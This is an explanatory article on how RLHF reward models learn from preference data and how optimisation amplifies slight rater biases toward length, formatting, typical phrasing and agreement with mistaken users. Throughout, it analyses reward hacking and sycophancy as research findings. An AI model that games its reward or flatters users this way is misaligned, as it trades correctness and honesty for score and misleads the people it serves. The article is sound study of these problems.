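# Reward-model self-bias amplification: how training rewards fluency and style over substance

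## How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, its prediction of how strongly people would prefer that answer. Developers train it on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the answer that a person (or sometimes another language model) preferred. They then adjust the language model behind a chat assistant so that its answers score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

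A reward model's score is a stand-in for human judgement, and it has known faults. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five high-quality reward models and still found biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). A language model trained to raise the score can learn these biases.

### From two answers to a score

MultiPref, a public collection of about 10,000 preference pairs, contains the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One answer is 53 words long and mainly says that it depends on the recipient's taste. The other is 356 words long and works through a numbered list of factors. Four raters judge each pair, and each rater picks one answer or declares a tie. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reprints this pair as an example of raters disagreeing about how much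 detail they want.

Suppose three of the four preferred the long answer. Developers usually keep the majority's choice, so the dataset records that the long answer beat the short one for this prompt. The reward model typically starts as a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. During training, it scores both answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the winner's score relative to the loser's.

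A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores to choices. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of answers A and B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% probability that raters will prefer either one. The probability that they will prefer the higher-scoring answer is 55% for a difference of 0.2, 73% for a difference of 1, and 88% for a difference of 2. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the answer the raters chose. This penalty is 0.31 if that answer was ahead by 1 point, 0.69 if the scores were level, and 1.31 if it was behind by 1, so the weights change most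 when the model confidently gives the other answer a higher score.

The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to the necklace question would change no prediction, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself, and scores for different prompts are not directly comparable.

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the classic example of the full procedure. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and first trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate answers that the contractors had written. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to a prompt. Each ranking provided many comparisons, since nine answers contain 36 pairs. The researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these rankings, then trained the language model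 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

### From a score to a trained policy

In that last step the language model in training is the policy, and a frozen copy of it from before the step is the reference policy. The policy writes an answer to the necklace question, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. No human looks at these answers. The quantity to maximise is

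$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer that the policy $\pi$ wrote, and $r$ the reward model's score. The second term is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under the policy than under the reference. The number β sets the price. At β = 0.04, the standard setting that Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used in *A Long Way to Go*, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy costs about 0.09 points of score. That is less than half of the 0.2 that corresponds to a 55–45 preference.

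The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble the ones it was trained on. It also keeps the policy from collapsing into a single high-scoring answer. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference policy. Some papers, such as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, weight the penalty by 1/β instead, so a large β means a weak penalty. The optimal policy under this objective has an exact formula, which reweights the reference policy's answers by their scores.

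Best-of-n sampling uses the same reward model without changing the policy's weights. The policy writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. A larger n gives the score more influence over the answer the user sees. Even a score as crude as length changes the output. When Singhal and colleagues kept the longest of the same model's eight answers to each question in a question-answering dataset, the average length rose from 100 tokens (word pieces) to 141.

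Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the policy can learn from the preference pairs in a single training stage. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference policy. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the policy acts as its own implicit reward model. If the preferred answers in the data tend to be longer, DPO learns from that tendency too.

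### What a comparison leaves out

The label on the necklace pair records only that the long answer won, not why. The raters may have valued the extra considerations, liked the numbered list, or taken length as a sign of effort. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected expert comparisons of long research reports. They consider such judgements too coarse to use directly as detailed training feedback, and trained a second model to turn them into explicit criteria.

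The problem is partly mathematical because many different reward functions fit the same preference data, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution*. If complete answers in a dataset are nearly always long, a function that rewards length and one that rewards completeness predict nearly the same choices. Collecting more pairs of the same sort will not distinguish them, but pairs in which the more complete answer is not the longer one would. When such pairs are scarce, the reward model can learn to reward a feature that merely accompanies good answers.

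*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) estimated how a reward model's scores varied with each of 19 text features when the others were held fixed. The model was an open one trained on 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-4 Turbo tagged the texts for the features. Harmless text scored 2.09 points above harmful text. Eloquent text scored 0.81 points above non-eloquent text, which would correspond to a 69% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula. The eloquence gap was 1.40 in an earlier version of the model that had not been trained on these pairs, so this training weakened the preference for eloquence. A regression on tags cannot rule out that the eloquent texts were also better in some way that the 19 tags missed.

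Raters also disagree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters who produced their training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Their reward models matched the choices of raters outside the training group in 69.6% of cases. A reward model with 70% accuracy on such data therefore predicts a rater's choice nearly as well as another human would.

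Carelessness may explain some of this disagreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% where they discussed the comparisons with each other. Zhang and colleagues, who studied open-ended chat prompts, found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of pairs in a second dataset, HelpSteer2, and attribute most of them to individual taste. The findings probably differ because a summary can be checked against a source text and gift advice can't. People are not fully consistent with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants who repeated their comparisons after three days chose the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases, and in 58.6% of the cases where they had first called an answer only slightly better. The sample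 is tiny, but a small preference for good presentation could most easily decide the label in these narrow calls.

Random errors by raters pull score differences towards zero but leave the order of the answers intact, so disagreement alone does not produce a bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that errors that always go in the same direction do produce one. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers, one with bullet points and one without, and choose the bulleted one 55% of the time. The reward model that best fits their choices scores the bulleted answer 0.2 points higher. More data from the same raters would only make this estimate more precise.

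The reward model also does not reliably reflect the raters' uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues tested a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, on the MultiPref dataset. On pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, the model gave the answer it scored higher an average 84% chance of winning. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, the average was still 76%.

### Style, substance and reward hacking

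Substance is what an answer says, including whether it is correct, relevant and complete. A style feature is a property of the answer's form that can change while the content stays the same, such as length, bold text, lists, tone or expressed confidence. Setting the same words of the 53-word necklace answer as bullet points, with the key phrases in bold, changes only its style. Inserting the claim that silver never tarnishes makes the answer wrong but leaves its style the same.

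Real pairs usually differ in both style and substance. The 356-word answer is longer and has a list, but it also covers more factors. Singhal and colleagues concede that rewarding length may be legitimate, because longer answers can carry more information. Style can also help the reader directly, depending on who is reading. A numbered list makes assembly instructions easier to follow, and may help someone choosing between six kinds of necklace. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of the disagreements in their two datasets and found that verbosity played a part in 38% and 44% of them, and format in 20% and 32%. A reward model may therefore be right to give lists some credit, but it errs when it rewards them on prompts where they help nobody, or rewards them enough to outweigh an error.

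Reward hacking means raising the score without making the improvement it was supposed to measure. A model can do this without intending to. If confident answers score higher, training makes confident answers more probable, whether or not they are right. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper by the method's developers, warned that testing a policy on the same raters who trained it shows only that the policy fits those raters, and that training gives models an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process.

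Amplification refers more narrowly to a countable change, in which a style feature becomes more common in the policy's answers than in the reference policy's because the reward favours it. It can occur without reward hacking, as when a policy learns to use more lists and readers understand its answers better.

### Two meanings of "self-bias amplification"

"Self-bias amplification" has no settled meaning. It can refer to a reward model's own biases growing as a policy trains against its score. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) defines such biases as consistent and undesirable preferences of the reward model, and Shapira and colleagues use "amplification" to describe how optimisation enlarges them. The phrase can also refer to a model overrating its own writing. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use it this way, defining self-bias as the degree to which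 a language model favours its own output. They estimate it by comparing the model's grades with an outside measure of quality, and track how it changes as the model repeatedly revises its text.

From here on, "amplification" on its own has the first meaning, and "self-preference" means a model's tendency to grade its own answers, or answers that resemble them, more highly than their quality warrants. A reward model can strongly favour long answers without ever having seen its own writing, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The two combine when a model supplies the reward for its own training. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes how a model that is confidently wrong can give its own mistake too high a reward, and the next round of training then reinforces the mistake.

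## How training turns a slight preference into a strong habit

If raters choose bulleted answers 55% of the time, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to give bullets an extra 0.2 points, and a policy trained against that model can end up using bullets in nine answers out of ten. This happens because training maximizes the average score after the KL penalty rather than reproducing the raters' 55–45 split. The bonus is small, but it is always available, so the policy does best by using bullets almost every time.

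### The optimal policy

For a given reward model and a given β, one policy maximises the score minus the KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula takes each answer's probability under the reference policy and multiplies it by the exponential of the answer's score divided by β. The factor $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. Shapira and colleagues give a short proof that no other policy does better. Solving the formula for the score and substituting the result into the training objective gives

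$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so the objective is highest there.

Now suppose that answers with some feature score $b$ points more than answers without it, and that the two groups otherwise score alike. $Z(x)$ is common to all answers to a prompt, so it drops out of the odds:

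$$\text{odds under } \pi^* = \text{odds under } \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \times e^{b/\beta}$$

For bullets, $e^b$ is the raters' odds, 55/45. Dividing $b$ by β raises those odds to the power 1/β. At β = 1, training would multiply the model's odds of using bullets by 55/45, or about 1.2. At β = 0.1 it multiplies them by $(55/45)^{10}$, or about 7.4, and at β = 0.05 by $(55/45)^{20}$, or about 55.

If 20% of the reference policy's answers have bullets, the odds of bullets start at 1 to 4. Although nobody in this example has more than a slight preference for bullets, training raises the odds to about 1.9 to 1 (65% of answers) at β = 0.1 and to about 14 to 1 (93%) at β = 0.05.

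The effect of these β values depends on the scale of the scores. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different policies. The usual accuracy test for a reward model checks only the ranking, so it can't show how much training will amplify a feature.

### Why style can outrun substance

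Being correct may well earn a bigger bonus than having bullets, but the policy has to produce a correct answer before the reward model can reward it. Take a hard question that the reference policy answers correctly 1% of the time. Suppose raters, who can't easily check, prefer the correct answer 60% of the time. Its bonus is then 0.41 points, twice that of bullets. The formula gives these shares:

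| β | Bullets (preferred 55% of the time) | Correct answer (preferred 60% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 97% |

At β = 0.1, most answers have bullets and most are still wrong. The share of correct answers matches the share with bullets only when β falls to about 0.064, where both are about 85%. Correctness earns the larger bonus, but it becomes more common than bullets only under strong optimisation.

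Bullets gain share faster than the correct answer at first, despite their smaller bonus, because the starting policy already writes both bulleted and plain answers and so has plenty of probability to move from one to the other. As 1/β grows from zero, a feature's share $p$ grows at the rate $b\,p(1-p)$, where $b$ is its bonus. At the start, that rate is 0.032 for bullets, eight times the 0.004 for the correct answer.

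Best-of-n sampling shows this more plainly. If eight answers are drawn from this reference policy, at least one has bullets 83% of the time, and at least one is correct 8% of the time. Even a perfect judge of correctness could therefore pick a correct answer at most 8% of the time.

PPO approximates the formula only near convergence and with a flexible enough model, so limited compute and model capacity keep real training runs short of the optimum. The shortfall probably affects the rare correct answer most, because the algorithm learns only from answers that the policy writes. About half the time, 64 attempts at the hard question produce no correct answer for training to reinforce. The table therefore shows where training is heading at each β. Measuring how far a particular run went requires counts from trained models, such as those that exist for length and formatting.

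### Fluency as a bonus for typical text

Fluency, unlike the presence of bullets, comes in degrees. One rough measure is the probability a language model assigns to the text, which is higher for stock phrases and predictable word order than for odd phrasing. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use this measure to study what they call typicality bias, a tendency of raters to prefer conventional text. They base the hypothesis on findings in psychology that people like what they have met before and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

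Their model splits the score into the answer's real usefulness and a bonus proportional to its log-probability under the reference policy:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

(They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels.) Putting this score into the optimal-policy formula turns the bonus into an extra power of the reference probability, because $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$ is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$:

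$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Any exponent above 1 makes likely answers likelier and unlikely ones rarer. Suppose the reference policy produces four equally good jokes about coffee 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the shares become 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. If α is four times β, the exponent is 5, and the policy produces the first joke 79% of the time and the last one about once in 1,300 attempts. When many answers are equally useful, training favors the most typical ones. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

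To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other answer in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being judged more helpful.

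The coefficient of 0.57 has to be rescaled before it goes into the exponent, because the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the regression in *Verbalized Sampling* uses the average per token. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then 1.06, compared with 6.7 without rescaling.

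Even a small exponent matters because the total log-probabilities of long answers differ so much. If the reward model reproduces the raters' odds of 1.42 in favor of the more typical answer, then at β = 0.1 training multiplies that answer's odds against its rival by 1.42^10, or about 33.

Some of the measured preference for typical text may also be a preference for clear text. Two answers can be equally correct while one of them rambles, and the rambling one will often be both less probable and less helpful. A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* is even weaker because it doesn't hold correctness fixed. In that test, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs across four preference datasets.

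The proposed remedy changes only the prompt. The user asks for five answers with their probabilities. For jokes, this raised a measure of diversity from 30.0 to 62.5, averaged across models, while quality, as graded by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell from 84.0 to 82.8. Most of the diversity gain seems to come from asking for several jokes at once, since a plain request for five jokes reached 58.8. Both prompts show that the models could still produce varied jokes after training.

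*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce more varied output than the data they should match. It also reports that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, can correct both too much variety and too little. That result doesn't cover training on preferences, which the paper describes as reducing diversity.

### When a feature grows and when it shrinks

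A constant bonus is the simplest case. In practice the answers with a feature have a spread of scores, some high and some low, and so do the answers without it. Shapira and colleagues worked out the general condition. Let $p$ be the feature's share under the reference policy. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's answers that have the feature, and $m_0$ the same average over those that don't. Then the optimal policy changes the share by

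$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

The feature becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. When β is large, so that optimisation is weak, this condition reduces to whether answers with the feature score higher on average than answers without it. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these two averages the mean reward gap. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the reference policy nearly always or nearly never shows the feature, which is why the correct answer in the earlier example spread slowly.

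The feature doesn't have to cause the higher score to meet this condition. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that selection by reward models with no bias towards a feature can still make the feature more common when it tends to accompany better answers.

Only comparisons between an answer with a feature, such as bullets, and one without it can teach the reward model to score the two groups differently. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly and data is unlimited, the mean reward gap across these pairs equals the average log-odds that raters choose the answer with the feature. For example, if raters choose bullets 55% of the time in every pair, that average is about 0.2.

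A style can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score, because log-odds give great weight to lopsided defeats. Suppose nine in ten bulleted answers beat plain ones 60% of the time, and the tenth is so poor that it loses 99% of the time. Bulleted answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score is 0.09 points lower than that of plain answers. Weak optimisation would therefore make bullets rarer, even though most bulleted answers are preferred to plain ones.

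When the formula only approximately fits the raters, the leaning guarantees a positive gap only if it is larger than an error term. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four answers with an average log-odds of +0.32 in favour of the feature, but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07.

Stronger optimisation can reverse the direction of the change, because the exponential weighting favours the highest scores more as β falls. Suppose every answer that agrees with a mistaken user scores 1. Of the answers that correct the user, 90% score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually well written, score 5. Corrections average 0.5, so weak optimisation (β = 10) raises agreement slightly, from 50% of answers to 51%. Strong optimisation (β = 1) lowers it to 15%, because the few high-scoring corrections get most of the weight. A feature that scores badly on average can also spread under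 strong optimisation if a few answers with it score extremely well, so comparing only average scores can lead an auditor to predict the wrong direction.

Shapira and colleagues wrote this analysis about sycophancy, but most of it applies more widely. They prove the results on optimisation, including a version for best-of-n sampling, for any bounded property of an answer. Their link from raters to rewards requires only that answers be divided into two groups, so it also applies to bold text or a confident tone. However, one conjecture is specific to agreement. They suggest that people who label answers to their own prompts will produce more sycophantic reward models than independent labellers do, because prompt writers often share the mistake in the question.

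### Testing the condition and correcting the reward

The researchers tested how often real reward models have a positive gap, using factual questions in which a user pushes a view, for example by suggesting a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

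They then ran best-of-n sampling with a different policy. Choosing from more answers made the output more sycophantic where the reward models had favoured agreement and less sycophantic where they had favoured correction. This is good evidence that the sign of the gap predicts the direction of change. It also means the reward models favoured correction on most prompts.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so they probably also differed in tone and hedging, and the researchers did not control for length. A reward model that simply prefers an encouraging style would show the same gap. This weakens a claim about sycophancy more than it weakens the general argument about amplification.

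Their proposed correction is to subtract a penalty λ from the score of every answer that has the unwanted feature:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

With a constant bonus, λ equals $b$, and the penalty cancels the bonus exactly. In general, the penalty returns the feature to its share under the reference policy. It gives the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result among all those that do not exceed that share. It does not push the feature below that share, so if the reference policy is already too sycophantic, the trained policy will be too.

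The formula requires a separate λ for each prompt, which would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds the average steady across prompts. Both versions need a reliable detector for the feature. Length is trivial to measure, but agreement is harder to detect, and a policy trained against a faulty detector can learn to exploit its errors. They did not train a policy with the correction, so it remains theoretical.

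### When a higher score means a worse answer

The discussion so far concerns how common a feature becomes, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens to quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold score. They used its choices to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised policies against those.

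The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. This pattern is called over-optimisation. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - c\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - c \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2c$, and at twice that distance the gain has fallen to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data with n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it still fit for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing.

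In their reinforcement-learning runs, the KL penalty only made the policy stop moving away from the initial policy sooner, as ending the run early would have. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold score. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score still rises, but more slowly. A style bonus unrelated to quality similarly wastes some of the optimisation without making answers worse. For the gold score to drop, the proxy's errors must follow some other pattern, such as being concentrated among the answers it scores highest.

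The experiment also can't reveal biases in the gold reward model, because its curves only show how far a proxy departs from that model. The gold model learned from human raters and may have picked up their biases. If it overvalues fluent text, a policy whose writing becomes smoother and emptier will appear to improve.

Over-optimisation follows similar curves even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models held closer to the reference policy, relied more on simple features such as length, which fits the idea that models pick up easy features first.

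### More data and more reward models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a policy should move given the amount of preference data behind its reward model. In their theoretical model, the improvement in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2\rho M)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and ρ is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two quantities inside the brackets is smaller sets the limit. Data helps very slowly, since ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. Moving the policy further than the data supports risks over-optimisation.

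They tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

In this model, the comparisons are either exact or randomly noisy and never favour a style, so a larger dataset brings the proxy closer to the gold reward. Human raters do favour some styles, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can keep their typicality bias.

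Training several reward models and combining their scores is another defence. Aouad and colleagues list such ensembles among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation, citing Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) among others. Averaging reduces errors that differ between models. If five reward models make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.22.

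Averaging the scores of five reward models doesn't remove errors that all five share. If they all learned from raters who chose bulleted answers 55% of the time, each model gives bullets about 0.2 extra points, and so does the average. Using the lowest of the five scores is more cautious, but it doesn't help either, because that score also includes the extra 0.2.

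## Longer answers that earn higher scores

Length is the easiest style feature to count, which makes it a good first test of whether training turns a slight bias in preference data into a strong one in the model. By 2023 several research groups had noticed that RLHF made answers longer, but most dismissed this as a by-product of the training algorithm. Singhal and colleagues studied the effect that year and published a conference version in 2024. Their models are small and old by current standards, but later work on length builds on their measurements.

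### Answers before and after training

The study used three sets of preference data. WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons in which people chose between two answers to an open-ended question. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies that a language model wrote and no person judged. The rejected reply came from a prompt that asked for a bad reply, for example by including an instruction to be unhelpful.

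For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model based on Llama-7B, then used PPO to train a policy of the same size against it. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

Before PPO, the policy answered a WebGPT prompt about why adults don't roll out of bed with one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it wrote a paragraph that added discomfort, fear of injury, personal choice and medical conditions as reasons, and concluded that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

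### How much of the gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues separated the effect of length from everything else by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing the average score in each bin before and after training. Suppose 100-token answers always score 0, 200-token answers always score 1, and training shifts most answers from 100 tokens to 200. The overall average rises, but the average within each bin stays the same, so the whole improvement comes from length.

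On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 points, and 0.02 points of that gain (2%) remained when answers of equal length were compared. The share that remained was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few of the original answers were as long as the new ones, which left little to compare within each bin. When the researchers tripled the KL penalty, the answers stayed near 120 tokens and the share rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain. The Stack figure may look better than it should, since its answers started close to the 256-token limit and had little room to grow.

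This method also counts the effects of anything correlated with length as effects of length. If long answers score well because they cover more of the question, the method treats that as a gain from length.

### Rewarding length and nothing else

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at the number of tokens:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length of } y}{L} - 1\right|$$

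The score is highest when the answer has the target length $L$, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated judges built from OpenAI language models compared the resulting answers with the starting model's. The table gives the win rates, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
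| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences. Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated judges may also be biased towards longer answers, which would inflate the figures in the first two rows.

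That can't be the whole explanation, though. On WebGPT and RLCD, the methods in the last two rows produced longer answers than PPO with the length formula and a KL penalty, yet they won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the difference. The reference policy would rarely pad an answer with repetition, so the penalty for doing so is large, and the policy may lose less reward by lengthening an answer with more description. They did not test this directly.

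A policy that beats its starting model may have learned nothing from the content of the preference data. To show that a reward model has captured more than length, researchers need to compare it with a rule that only counts tokens.

### From a weak leaning to a strong correlation

The preference data favors long answers only slightly, with the longer answer preferred in 56% to 63% of comparisons. But the reward models' scores followed length closely. The researchers measured this by having the policy write eight answers to each prompt and calculating the correlation between length and score within each set.

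| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing the data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing the data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

A reward model can favor longer answers only slightly and still have scores that correlate strongly with length, because correlation measures how consistently the score rises with length, not how much it rises. A reward model that added a thousandth of a point per token and ignored everything else would have a perfect correlation of 1 with length. It would score an answer with 130 extra tokens 0.13 points higher, which corresponds to a 53% preference. But with β at 0.04, as in these experiments, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of that longer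 answer by about 26.

WebGPT has the weakest leaning toward longer answers and the strongest correlation, so the size of the leaning doesn't determine how heavily a reward model relies on it. What else the model learns probably matters more. On WebGPT, the model was only six points more accurate than a rule of always choosing the longer answer.

To see how reliance on length develops, Singhal and colleagues trained each reward model for five passes through the data and recorded how far the preferred answer's score exceeded the rejected one's. For most pairs the average margin stayed close to zero, so the model had learned little from them. The larger the margin, the more often people had preferred the longer answer. In the overwhelming majority of pairs where the model scored the rejected answer much higher, people had preferred the shorter answer.

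They conclude that a small number of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, may have an outsized influence on training. The pattern is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because any reward model that relies on length will be confidently right when the longer answer won and confidently wrong when it lost, whatever caused that reliance. A more direct test is to retrain on about half of the data, selected for the model's low confidence on it. The correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. Easy pairs therefore seem to explain a good part of the problem on Stack but little of it on the other two datasets.

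### Why balancing the data worked only once

An obvious remedy is to remove the length bias from the data. If there are more pairs in which the preferred answer is 20 tokens longer than pairs in which it is 20 tokens shorter, the researchers discard some of the longer-preferred pairs until the numbers match. They do the same for every other length difference.

On Stack this worked well. The correlation disappeared, and a policy trained against the new reward model wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the 203 it started with. The simulated judges preferred these answers to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. The new reward model was less accurate on the original test pairs, but some loss is expected because the preferred answers in those pairs still tend to be longer.

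On WebGPT, balancing also removed the correlation, but accuracy fell almost to chance. The reward model had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed, at 0.62, and Singhal and colleagues do not establish why. One possible reason is that balancing affects only the pairs in the dataset, while the correlation comes from new answers that the policy wrote. A reward model could learn from balanced pairs to reward engagement with the user's request. If the policy's longer answers engage more, their scores will still rise with length.

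In another change to the data, the researchers added pairs in which an answer to the right prompt beats a good answer to a different prompt, which rewards relevance. The correlations fell by about half, to between 0.35 and 0.43, without lowering accuracy. Policies trained against these reward models still wrote longer answers than the starting model, and on RLCD they wrote longer answers than ordinary PPO did (112 tokens against 94).

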